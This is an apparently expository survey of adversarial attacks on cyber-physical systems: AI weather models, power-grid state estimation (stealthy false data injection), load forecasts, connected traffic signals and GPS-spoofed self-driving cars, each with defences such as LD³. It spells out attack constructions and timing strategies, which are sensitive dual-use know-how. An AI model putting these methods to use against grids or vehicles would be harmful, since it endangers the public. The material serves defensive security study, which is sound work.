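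Physics-based models are harder to attack than neural networks, which come with easily computed gradients that physical simulations generally lack. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper that the technology company Eviden produced for ECMWF, makes this point and describes attacks on physics-based models as possible in principle but infeasible because of the resources they require. "Infeasible" is probably too strong, because forecasting centres have for decades computed the small initial changes that grow fastest in their physics-based models to build ensembles. Computing them takes a supercomputer and specialist knowledge, which would deter a gambler more than a hostile state.

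Training a model on altered inputs has helped with images and might raise the amount of noise an attack needs, but it could make weather forecasts worse. An image model can safely learn to ignore small changes, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. In the atmosphere, a small difference may decide whether a storm forms, so a weather model needs to respond to it. Mahendran and colleagues therefore advise such training only where a model overreacts to changes that ought not to matter. The training also takes a lot of computation for models of this size.

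Better monitoring looks more promising than the variance test suggested. Deng and colleagues built a detector that learns the typical patterns of clean weather data and measures how far a new input departs from them. With a threshold that 95% of clean inputs pass, it caught Cyc-Attack in 30% of cases. When they gave more weight to the variables that the attack disturbs most, the rate rose to 80%, with no false alarms on the clean versions of the same storms. At the strictest threshold, which 99% of clean inputs pass, both versions missed every attack. The test covered only ten storms, with changes far larger than those in the GenCast study, and the researchers had given the detector examples of the attack it had to find. An adversary who knew about the detector could include it in the attack's objective and search for changes that pass.

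Mahendran and colleagues also recommend combining several models, since an adversary would then have to find changes that work on most of them. This helps if the models have different weaknesses. Imgrund and colleagues propose that military and space operations use only data from sources they trust. A forecasting centre could do the same, but satellites supply most of the data, and leaving out foreign ones would make every forecast less accurate to prevent a rare attack.

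The white paper reports that no one has observed an attack on an AI weather model outside research. It describes poisoning the training data as impractical, because alterations would stand out in such well-documented historical records. It describes changes to the live data as the more serious danger. It also names a financial motive for attacks, since weather affects money in insurance, farming, energy and commodity trading. The Paris case illustrated that motive two months later.

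ECMWF publishes its models so that other researchers can examine and improve them, but this also gives adversaries the white-box access that all three attacks require. Withholding a model would slow an adversary down, but perhaps not for long, because the historical weather data are also public and a well-funded group could train a similar model and use it to compute the changes. The value of secrecy depends largely on whether changes computed on one weather model also mislead another, which none of the three studies reports.

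## Power grids: false meter readings that pass the error check

Operators of an electricity grid estimate its state from many imperfect meter readings. The laws of electricity relate these readings to each other, so a single false value is usually inconsistent with nearby readings. But an adversary who knows how the grid is built can use the same laws to compute a set of false readings that are consistent with each other and pass the standard error check.

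### Estimating the state of a grid

A control centre continuously receives meter readings from substations. Some meters measure the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Others measure the power flowing along each line. Software uses these readings to estimate the voltage angle at every bus, because the differences between the angles determine how power flows. Operators use the estimate to set generator output and to check whether the grid could survive losing a line or a power station.

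In the simplest version, the readings follow a linear formula:

z = Hx + e.

Here z holds the m readings, x the n unknown angles and e the meters' errors. The matrix H depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. Engineers call this the DC model, although it approximates a grid that runs on alternating current.

There are more readings than unknowns, so the software looks for the state that fits them best:

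x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. It then computes the residual z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those that the estimated state would produce. If the residual's length ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data. Operators choose τ so that ordinary meter errors rarely cause an alarm.

### Why the residual test misses some false readings

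Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get past this test. Suppose an adversary adds a vector a to the readings and chooses it so that a = Hc for some vector c. The new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate moves by c while the residual stays the same. This holds for any c, however large, because the test only checks whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, and the false readings fit a possible state that is not the actual one.

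For example, if three equally accurate meters measure one quantity, H is a column of three ones and the best estimate is the average of their readings. If the meters' typical error is 0.1 and the operator accepts false alarms 1% of the time, the threshold is about 0.30.

| Readings | Estimate | Length of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.14 | No |
| 12.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.67 | 1.64 | Yes |
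| 12.0, 12.1, 9.9 | 11.33 | 1.76 | Yes |
| 12.0, 12.1, 11.9 | 12.00 | 0.14 | No |

Raising one meter by 2 causes an alarm, but raising all three by 2 does not. When two are raised, a traditional remedy after the alarm is to discard the reading with the largest residual and estimate again. This removes 9.9, the only correct reading, and leaves two false readings that are consistent with each other and give an estimate of 12.05. Power engineers knew that related errors could make this procedure discard the wrong readings, and they developed methods that examine several suspect readings together. These methods still use the residual to detect errors, so an injection of the form Hc passes them too.

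### What the adversary must know and control

The adversary needs to know H, which changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes a line out of service. Normally only the control centre has the current version. The adversary also has to tamper with the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or alter their readings before the estimation software uses them.

In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that a hidden attack always exists if the adversary controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns. Their largest test grid has 300 buses, 1,122 meters and 300 unknowns, so any 823 meters are enough. An adversary who can choose the meters needs far fewer. A bus at the end of a single line affects only four readings, which are the power entering and the flow measured at each end of the line. Four meters were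 enough to cause some error in all five test grids, and the search took about a tenth of a second in the largest. Causing a chosen error at one bus without disturbing the rest required about 10 meters in the median case and fewer than 40 in the worst. With a random 30% of the meters, the adversary could construct an attack about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid, but only about 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid.

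An operator can prevent hidden attacks by securing a set of meters whose readings determine the whole state by themselves. A hidden attack must leave these readings unchanged, so c must be zero. Such a set needs at least n meters, which is 300 of the 1,122 in the largest test grid. In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough, provided the software never discards its reading as an outlier. Securing more than a quarter of a grid's meters is expensive, but an operator could start with the places where an adversary needs only four meters.

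Later work has reduced the adversary's need to know H. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found that residual tests can also fail for the full alternating-current model, even when the adversary lacks detailed knowledge of the grid. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) presents a neural network that learns from past readings how power and voltage vary together, then alters only the meters under the adversary's control. On a score that combines stealth with effect on the estimate, it reached 18.69%, against 5.61% for the best competing attack. The score is useful for comparing attacks but is not a success rate. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that machine-generated readings that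 fool existing detectors may still differ statistically from real ones in their residuals, for instance because they contain too little random error.

### Test grids and working grids

All of these attacks took place in simulations. The smaller test grids represent parts of the power system in the American Midwest in the early 1960s, and the 300-bus grid dates from 1993. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses and looked for physical damage as well as wrong estimates. They found injections that lead the operator to set the generators according to a false state, which pushes the real flow on a line past its limit. Liu and colleagues caution that experienced control-room staff might notice something odd before a line overloaded.

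*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the engineering association IEEE, lists several real incidents on working grids, including the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016. It describes these as coordinated intrusions that caused outages, and attributes none of the incidents to false meter readings. One likely reason is that an intruder with enough access to a control centre to copy H may be able to switch equipment off directly, which is much simpler. Some cases could have gone unnoticed because a hidden injection raises no alarm, but an overloaded line or a blackout would normally lead to an investigation. Although the mathematical result is certain, its practical importance remains unproven.

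### Fooling a learned detector and the physics together

Researchers have responded to Liu's result by training neural networks to tell normal readings from false ones. Such a detector can catch an injection that passes the residual test because it also learns which states are usual. For example, a demand of 12 may be physically possible but very rare at three in the morning.

An adversary can try to fool the detector as they would an image classifier, by using the gradient of its score to shift every input slightly. Zografopoulos and colleagues found that larger perturbations quickly raised the success rate on images while barely changing how the pictures looked. On grid readings, the success rate stayed low as the residual grew, and the residual test raised an alarm before the perturbations were large enough to fool the learned detector.

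This happens because the gradient is computed without using H. Any part of a shift that does not have the form Hc makes the readings inconsistent with each other. With three meters, only equal shifts of all three keep the readings consistent. The adversary therefore has to search among consistent injections, replacing c with c + δ and looking for a δ for which the detector classifies z + H(c + δ) as normal. In the 300-bus grid, this leaves at most 300 numbers to adjust instead of 1,122. An adversary who controls only the four meters around an end-of-line bus can adjust only one number, the size of the false shift.

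Adding δ to c also changes the error the attack causes. This is a problem for a grid adversary, who chose c to cause a particular error, whereas an altered image succeeds whenever the classifier mislabels it. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks can pass both checks, but that attacks with higher success rates generally depart further from the original goal.

Harder attacks are not necessarily rare, at least in simulation. In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for four test grids, and the detectors worked well on ordinary false data. The researchers then created 1,000 adversarial injections, assuming an adversary who knew the model and its training data, and tested several defences.

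| Detector | Share of adversarial injections caught |
|---|---|
| No special defence | 30–40% |
| Distillation (training on another network's softened outputs) | 40–48% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 59–64% |
| Inputs padded with zeros | 93–95% |
| Inputs padded with random pseudo-features | 92–96% |

The last row shows the defence that Riya and colleagues propose. For each set of readings, a second model picks out those that matter least to the decision. The software draws random values that resemble those readings and appends them to the real ones before passing them all to the detector. It draws fresh values each time, so the adversary cannot predict the exact input.

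The results are impressive, but the explanation for them is doubtful. Riya and colleagues argue that padding adds columns to H, so an injection computed for the old matrix no longer fits. But an injection of the form Hc is also a combination of the larger matrix's columns, with zero weight on the new ones, so it would still pass. Padding with zeros also worked about as well as padding with random values. A more likely explanation is that the adversary computed the injections without knowing about the padding, and they did not work against a detector trained on different inputs. Riya and colleagues leave tests against an adaptive adversary for later, so for now the figures above 90% apply only to an adversary who does not know about the padding.

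### Defences that change over time

Zografopoulos and colleagues expect fixed defences to weaken because a grid runs for years, which gives an adversary time to study it. They favour moving-target defence, in which the operator keeps changing something the adversary needs to know. One version changes H by using devices on the power lines to adjust their reactance, a property that affects how much power flows through them. An injection computed from the old H may then leave a residual.

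Suppose the operator in the three-meter example secretly changes the system so that the third meter reads half the quantity, and the honest readings become 10.0, 10.1 and 4.95. An adversary who still adds 2 to each produces a residual of 0.87, well above the threshold. If the operator lowers the third reading by only 10%, the same attack leaves a residual of 0.09 and passes. Larger changes give better protection but also push power onto less economical routes. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) adds that an adversary with partial or delayed knowledge of the settings could learn the pattern behind them, so the changes need to be varied as well as frequent.

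Another version changes the detector. The operator trains a pool of different neural networks and combines their votes, which helps to the extent that an injection designed for one network fails on the others. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a combination of both versions that needs fewer neural networks and smaller changes to the grid.

Operators can also compare each estimate with recent ones. A sudden jump would stand out, but an adversary could raise the readings slowly, as in the river gauge example. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, proved that this kind of check rarely misses an attack, provided the attack exceeds a certain strength. They tested it on simulations of general linear systems, not of grids. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) notes that there are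 known ways to evade both checks over time and checks for patterns across many meters.

### False temperatures in the demand forecast

An adversary can also mislead a grid operator without tampering with meters. Large power stations take hours to start, so operators schedule them a day ahead using a forecast of demand (load). Demand depends heavily on temperature, and the forecasting software often gets temperatures from an online weather service. An adversary could falsify the temperatures from that service or attack the weather model itself.

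In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered the temperature data fed to three neural networks that predicted electricity demand in Switzerland. With correct temperatures, the forecasts were wrong by 1.5 to 1.7% on average. Changes of up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) raised that error to between 9 and 13%. Even changes of at most 1 °F moved some forecasts by more than 500 megawatts, while Swiss demand is typically 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts.

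They tried both black-box approaches, a trained copy and queries to the real model. For the queries, they raised and lowered each temperature x_k slightly and estimated the gradient from the difference between the forecasts:

∂f/∂x_k ≈ (f(x + δe_k) − f(x − δe_k)) / 2δ,

where e_k picks out the k-th temperature and δ is a small step. The queries worked somewhat better, although the copy had the unrealistic advantage of learning from the same data as the original.

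Chen and colleagues used the false forecasts to schedule seven generators in a simulated power system. Forecasts that were too high mostly wasted money, while forecasts that were too low left too few generators running. In a ten-week test, the system had to cut off some customers on 27% of days when the attack used the copy and 31% when it used the queries. These percentages probably exaggerate the danger, because the simulation had no imports and could not start another generator at short notice. There is stronger evidence that the attacks distort the forecasts.

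*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) reviews how researchers later extended the attacks to wind and solar power. They found that false forecasts could cause high costs and possibly instability in simulated grids. Wind forecasts were especially vulnerable at high wind speeds. Training on altered data made wind and solar forecasts more robust but less accurate, and the same loss of accuracy makes such training risky for weather models.

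Kortmann and Cramer attacked the electricity price forecasts that factories use to move production to cheap hours. Their model predicted German prices from forecasts of demand, wind and sun and from the previous day's prices. The attack tried to make the model predict an inverted version of the real price curve, so that factories would buy power when it was expensive. To keep the changes inconspicuous, the researchers removed any that implied sunshine at night. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their savings from shifting production. This is fairly reassuring because the adversary had white-box access to the price model. But Kortmann and Cramer also found that the direction of the changes mattered more than their size, and suggest that an attack designed around the factory's own scheduling software would be a stricter test.

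### Which sources to check first

An operator with hundreds of meters and several outside feeds cannot verify everything, and has to decide where to begin. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, propose ranking groups of sources by how visibly an adversary who controlled them would have to act. For each group they compute

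Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ among all changes b with u·b = 1,

where J describes how the detector's residual responds to changes in those sources, and u how the decision responds. Γ is thus the least evidence that an adversary must leave for each unit of harm.

In the three-meter example, an adversary who moves the estimate by 1 produces a residual of at least 2.45 by altering one meter, 1.22 by altering two, and zero by altering all three. At an alarm threshold of 0.30, the adversary could therefore shift the estimate undetected by about 0.12 with one meter and about 0.25 with two, if ordinary meter errors added nothing to the residual.

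Chebolu and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels, not on a grid. Their detector caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But when they paired groups of one to four channels with four different decisions, an adversary could influence the decision with almost no effect on the detector in 64.7% of the combinations. The ranking depends on the decision. For the same two sensors, Γ was about 450 times higher for judging the rig's cooler than for judging its pressure accumulator.

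Checking ten cases in order of Γ typically found four in which an attack made a faulty machine look healthier without triggering an alarm. Random order found none, and ranking by how close the detector already was to an alarm found two. Ranking sources by their influence on the decision also found four, so Γ's main advantage is that it shows where the detector misses manipulation, and an operator can add an independent check there. In a second test, on crop data from five sources, 6 of the 31 possible groups of sources had a harmful blind spot. Verifying the fertiliser figures directly reduced this to two, and verifying the planted area as well removed them all.

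Γ is defined for an adversary who already controls the sources, so an operator has to estimate separately how likely that control is. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), on demand forecasts during recovery from a blackout, notes that weather data often come from outside companies over external connections, where an adversary can intercept them more easily than a grid's internal readings. A temperature feed may therefore be worth checking before a substation meter with a lower Γ.

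## Roads: traffic lights and cars misled by false positions

A traffic light that plans from the positions of approaching cars depends on devices that belong to the drivers, whereas a grid operator owns most of its meters. A self-driving car depends partly on satellite signals, which a nearby radio transmitter can imitate. Two studies published in 2018 and 2020 showed in simulation how false positions could jam a junction or push a car out of its lane. Later researchers have found simpler versions of both attacks and tested a few defences.

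### A traffic light that plans from reported positions

The US Department of Transportation sponsored a traffic-light controller called I-SIG (Intelligent Traffic Signal System). Cars with a suitable radio broadcast their position and speed, and a roadside computer uses these messages to decide how long each light stays green. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6%. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) investigated how much harm a single car broadcasting false data could do in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*.

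The controller manages eight streams of traffic, called phases, such as cars turning left from the north. A plan sets the order and length of the green lights in stages, and two stages cover all eight phases. The software estimates how many seconds each car needs to reach the stop line and enters the car in a table with a row for each arrival time from 0 to 130 seconds and a column for each phase. An algorithm called COP (Controlled Optimization of Phases) then looks for the plan with the lowest total delay. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the best overall plan from the best solutions to smaller problems. If no car has requested a phase, COP skips it.

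In theory, COP can plan as many stages as it takes to serve every car, but the roadside computer has to finish within five to seven seconds. Planning just three stages took it more than three seconds, so the developers limited plans to two. In normal traffic, two-stage plans caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage plans. If two stages cannot serve every car, I-SIG keeps the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then compares their delays.

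### Why one late car delays everyone

Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the transmitter of one car, perhaps parked at a petrol station beside the junction. The car has a valid certificate, so its messages carry a genuine signature, but they give a false position and speed.

One false report adds one car to the table, so there are only 131 × 8 = 1,048 possibilities. The researchers took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, tried every possible report on each, and kept the one that delayed the real cars most. The worst report increased the delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. That makes delays about 23% longer than they would be without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.23).

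The most damaging false report nearly always described a car that would arrive very late. Suppose this phantom car is due 30 seconds after the last real car in its phase, while ten cars wait for the next phase. Holding the green for the phantom delays those ten cars by a combined 300 seconds. Making the phantom wait for its next green might delay it by 40 seconds, so a planner that minimises delay should do that. But a two-stage plan gives each phase only one green, so a phantom that misses it is left unserved. Before comparing delays, I-SIG discards any plan that leaves a car unserved. The phantom therefore gets its green, and I-SIG may also lengthen the greens before it. Chen and colleagues call this the last vehicle advantage.

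When the plan has four or more stages, each phase gets a second green, and a very late phantom vehicle is no longer the best attack. In five-stage planning, the most damaging single phantom added only 11.5% to the delay. It typically requested a phase that no other vehicle needed, which wastes at least seven seconds of green, or arrived just after a green was due to end.

### One stopped car becomes a queue

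A faster roadside computer would therefore solve most of the problem if nearly every car had a transmitter. The US government expected transmitters to take 25 to 30 years to reach 95% of cars, even if the law required them in new ones. Until then, I-SIG has to estimate where the cars without transmitters are. It assumes that the queue ends at the rearmost stopped car reporting its position, and that cars fill the lane up to that point, one every 6.56 metres. An attacker who pretends to be stopped 300 metres back in an empty lane adds about 45 imaginary cars.

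For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues filmed an hour of traffic at a real junction, counted the cars and reproduced the traffic in a simulator. The attacker now sent false reports for the whole hour and had only a few seconds to choose each one. Trying a handful of promising reports usually worked almost as well as the full search.

| Cars with transmitters | Added delay, two-stage planning | Added delay, five-stage planning |
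|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Five-stage planning almost removes the danger when every car has a transmitter, but makes it two to three times worse when some cars lack one. The longer plan can postpone a waiting car to a later stage, so a persistent attacker can get the same car postponed repeatedly. Queues of cars turning left grew until they blocked the lanes for going straight. In one run, about 22% of the drivers who entered the worst-hit road after the jam began took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

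That figure comes from one road in one simulated run, so it illustrates how bad a jam can get rather than the effect of an average attack. Drivers in a real jam might also take another route. The weakness in the planning rule is better established, because the researchers ran the actual I-SIG software and could trace the damage to two design decisions.

### Learned controllers believe the queue too

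A controller that learns its own rules does not need COP or its stage limit, but it still depends on the reports. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, 2026) tested one that had learned by trial and error in a simulation of a junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds it chose one of eight phases, based on the reported queue in each lane and the waiting time of the first car. The average wait was 5.3 seconds, against 38.9 for lights on a fixed timetable.

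The attacker could only add phantom cars to the two lanes of one approach road. Ten per lane raised the average wait to 15.4 seconds, and twenty raised it to 27.2. The attacker chose these reports using a copy of the controller, trained by watching that one road. The copy was unnecessary, because always reporting the longest permitted queue raised the wait to 17.5 and 28.4 seconds. An attacker with white-box access who was limited to the same kind of report did about equally well, since there is little to optimize when the only possible false report is a longer queue. Reporting random extra cars was clearly less effective, with waits of 9.8 and 16.2 seconds.

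With ten phantoms per lane, the attack raised the wait on the other three roads from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds and slightly reduced it on the attacker's own road, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The shorter wait gives an ordinary impatient driver a motive, which the attack on I-SIG did not.

The attacked controller still beat the fixed timetable, unless the attacker had white-box access and could change every reported value in any direction, which raised the wait to 56 seconds. The timetable may have been a poor one, so the result offers only limited reassurance. Saleh and colleagues also assume a more capable attacker than Chen and colleagues did. Because a car with one signed identity cannot pose as twenty cars, the attacker needs either many false identities or control of the device that reports the queue for the whole road. In five other controllers that the team trained from scratch, ten phantoms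 per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, which suggests that the main example was one of the more vulnerable controllers.

### How a self-driving car works out where it is

A driverless car must locate itself to within centimetres, and no single sensor is reliable enough. GPS works almost everywhere, but buildings reflect its signals. Lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, can locate the car by matching its scan to a stored map, but rain or an outdated map can spoil the match. Motion sensors record acceleration and turning, but their errors accumulate. Most developers therefore combine all three, usually with a Kalman filter.

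The filter alternates between two steps. It first uses the motion sensors to predict the new position, then corrects the prediction with a reading from GPS or lidar. For a single coordinate, let x be the prediction and P its variance (the square of its typical error), and let z be the reading and R its variance. The corrected position is

x̂ = x + K(z − x), with K = P / (P + R).

This is the weighted average from weather forecasting again, with K close to 0 when the filter is sure of its prediction and close to 1 when it is unsure. The correction also reduces the variance to (1 − K)P, so the filter becomes more confident with every reading it accepts. To guard against faulty sensors, it ignores or limits a reading if

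(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841,

a threshold that about 5% of honest readings exceed.

A single false GPS reading can move the position estimate further when the filter's prediction is less certain. Suppose GPS has a typical error of 10 centimetres. If the prediction has a typical error of 5 centimetres, K is 0.2 and the filter accepts readings within 22 centimetres of the prediction, so a false reading can move the estimate by at most 4.4 centimetres. If the prediction's typical error is 20 centimetres, four times as large, K is 0.8 and the limit is 44 centimetres, so a false reading can move the estimate by up to 35 centimetres, about eight times as far.

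### The moments when GPS takes over

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the filter in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The filter was accurate to about 5 centimetres on real roads. The researchers took a recorded drive and searched for the false GPS readings that would move the position estimate furthest within ten seconds. In 71% of cases, even the most effective sequence moved it by less than 50 centimetres. A car has to be about 90 centimetres off to leave a local road and 2.4 metres off to enter the opposite lane. Apollo takes five lidar readings for every GPS reading, and these usually corrected the error before the next false one arrived.

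But in 14% of cases the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 metres. This happened when the filter's position estimate was uncertain and the lidar data matched the map poorly, so the filter temporarily gave GPS the most weight. Each false GPS reading it accepted moved the estimate, which made a larger offset acceptable the next time. Eventually the estimate was so far from the position given by the lidar that the outlier test rejected the lidar data, much as the grid software discarded its one correct meter.

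Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It depends on ordinary sensor noise. In artificial data without noise, the best attack never moved the estimate by more than 8 centimetres, so a laboratory test with clean data would have made the filter look safe.

The car moves in the opposite direction to the error in its position estimate, because Apollo constantly steers towards the centre of the lane. If the estimate drifts to the right, the car corrects to the left and leaves the lane on that side.

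### FusionRipper waits for its chance

An attacker outside the car cannot see how confident the filter is. In FusionRipper, an attack designed by Shen and colleagues, the attacker tests for this by following the car and transmitting GPS signals that are wrong by a small, constant distance to one side. These signals usually have little effect. When the car strays about 30 centimetres from the centre of the lane, enough to touch the line, the filter is probably in a period of low confidence. The attacker then multiplies the offset by a fixed factor at each reading. For example, an offset of half a metre that grows by 20% a second exceeds 3 metres after ten seconds.

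The researchers applied the attack to six recorded drives, starting at every possible moment. Given up to two minutes, it shifted the position estimate far enough that the car would leave the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and far enough that it would reach the opposite lane in at least 91%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. On the Apollo drive, the two stages together succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the constant offset alone, 10% for the growing offset alone, and 4% for random offsets.

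These rates are for the offset and growth factor that worked best on each drive, which an attacker would not know beforehand. When the researchers chose the values from four drives and tried them on a fifth, the average success rates were 84% and 81%. An attacker could find suitable values in half a day by riding in taxis of the same model.

The team also found that the car's own steering hardly disturbed the attack. In a simulator that ran the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The team did not attack a real car, partly because broadcasting false GPS signals is illegal. The attacker also has to track the victim's position to within centimetres from a moving vehicle, which the researchers assumed was possible but did not try. Apollo's filter was the only one of commercial quality that they could obtain, so the results may not apply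 to companies that keep their software private. The technology publication Synced (2021) reported that the team had contacted 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles, that 17 had begun to investigate, and that one was working on a fix.

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can time the attack by the car's motion instead of watching for small deviations. It showed that the filter gives GPS more weight while the car accelerates and that the same false offset does more damage at higher speed, whereas Shen and colleagues had concluded that the car's motion hardly mattered. The attack therefore starts when the car pulls away or cruises fast, which is much easier to see from outside than small deviations. It succeeded in 82% of attempts to force the car off the road and 73.5% of attempts to move it into the opposite lane, compared with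 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper.

The original FusionRipper paper had reported 84% and 74% with comparably large position errors, so part of the gap probably comes from differences in the set-up. Zhang and colleagues' more important advance was to test their attack on a real vehicle, a small driverless platform running Apollo. The vehicle struck the kerb, but it drove at no more than 4 metres per second, and the researchers fed the false positions into its software instead of broadcasting them. The test confirms that steering and planning do not protect the car from false positions, but it does not show that a transmitter on the road would work as well.

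### Planning an attack over several steps

FusionRipper is a simple policy, because the attacker's next action depends on the car's condition. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) proposes a way to compute such policies. It describes the car as a state machine, a list of modes with rules for moving between them. The paper's example has six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping the lane, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker wants the car in a target state, such as stopped in traffic, and can try to influence the car at every step.

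Let a† be the action that the attacker tries to cause in state s. The chance that the car's next state is s′ is then

T̃(s, a†, s′) = α · 1[T(s, a†) = s′] + (1 − α) · Σₐ P(a | s) · 1[T(s, a) = s′].

Here α is the chance that the attempt succeeds, which depends on s and a†. T(s, a) is the state that follows from action a, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The first part covers a successful attempt, and the second covers a failed one, where the car takes each action a with its usual probability P(a | s). Together with a reward for reaching the target, which shrinks the later it comes, this forms a Markov decision process. Standard methods can solve it to find the best action for every state.

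The attacker's best action now may depend on what happens two states later. Suppose the car is keeping its lane, and the attacker can make it stop by first making it either decelerate or park. Assume for simplicity that a failed attempt leaves the car in its current state. A transition that succeeds with probability p then takes 1/p steps on average.

| Route to the stopped state | Chance at first step | Chance at second step | Average number of steps |
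|---|---|---|---|
| By way of decelerating | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/0.6 + 1/0.5 ≈ 3.7 |
| By way of parking | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1/0.9 + 1/0.2 ≈ 6.1 |

The easier first step is the worse choice. If a failure at the second step sent the car back to keeping its lane, the difference would grow, to 5.3 steps against 10.6. For a defender, this means that protecting the sensors used for parking can change what an attacker does on the open road, even if the car ignores those sensors there. (At one point the paper has the attacker prefer the route with the smaller chance of success, but its formula implies the opposite.)

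Choi and colleagues present the paper as work in progress. Its three scenarios are illustrations and use no probabilities measured on a real car. In one, a car programmed to drive around obstacles does not stop for a single fake one, so the attacker has to simulate a blockage across several lanes. The model also assumes that a failed attempt has no effect, although a manipulated input might cause a third, unintended action. Measuring α for each sensor and state would be the hard part, and without those values the method cannot show how vulnerable any particular car is.

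### Signatures and plausibility checks

Authentication stops outsiders from inventing cars, but both studies of traffic lights show that a compromised device can still sign a false report. An honest driver's car can also sign one if its GPS receiver accepts false signals. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) transmitted false satellite signals to two commercial communication units made by Commsignia, one for cars and one for the roadside. The signals simulated drives at 90, 145 and 200 km/h. The car unit accepted them without detecting the attack and sent the wrong positions to the roadside unit.

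Authenticating the satellite signals themselves would help more. Galileo, the European counterpart of GPS, offers this, but Jiménez and colleagues report that its use in connected vehicles is still at a very early stage. Authentication would not stop every attack, because an attacker can record genuine signals and replay them.

Plausibility checks examine the content of a report instead of its sender. Saleh and colleagues suggest comparing the approach roads with each other and limiting how fast a reported queue can grow, though they have not tested either. If a lane can deliver one car every two seconds, at most five can join a queue between two of the Cologne controller's decisions. A sudden report of twenty extra cars would exceed that limit, but an attacker could add five at a time and reach twenty within 40 seconds.

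I-SIG has less information to check, because it knows about the attacker's car only from that car's own messages, which the attacker can make consistent with a normal drive. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the messages with data from sensors that the road authority controls, such as cameras or the detectors already buried at the stop line in many cities. A stop-line detector could show only afterwards that the late phantom car never came, so it is better suited to excluding a repeat offender than to stopping the first false report. Shen, Wan and colleagues developed this approach further in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, which combines roadside sensors with regularities in how traffic moves.

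### Checking the position against the lane markings

A car can check its estimated position against the lines on the road. Cameras for lane keeping are common, but the driverless systems that Shen and colleagues examined did not use them to check the filter. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents LD³, a defence that makes this check. If the filter places the car well to one side of the lane while the camera shows it in the middle, LD³ stops the car within its lane.

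On recorded drives, LD³ detected every FusionRipper attack before the car touched the line, with no false alarms. It also worked on a development vehicle the size of a normal car. Without LD³, that vehicle left its lane and the testers had to stop it by hand. Roads without markings were a minor gap, as only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal where there were no lines, because the attacker cannot choose when the filter's estimate becomes uncertain. Even an attacker who knew exactly how LD³ worked, and kept the offset small enough to avoid detection, could not push the car far enough to leave the road. Few researchers in this field test their defences against an attacker who adapts, so the evidence for LD³ is stronger than for most.

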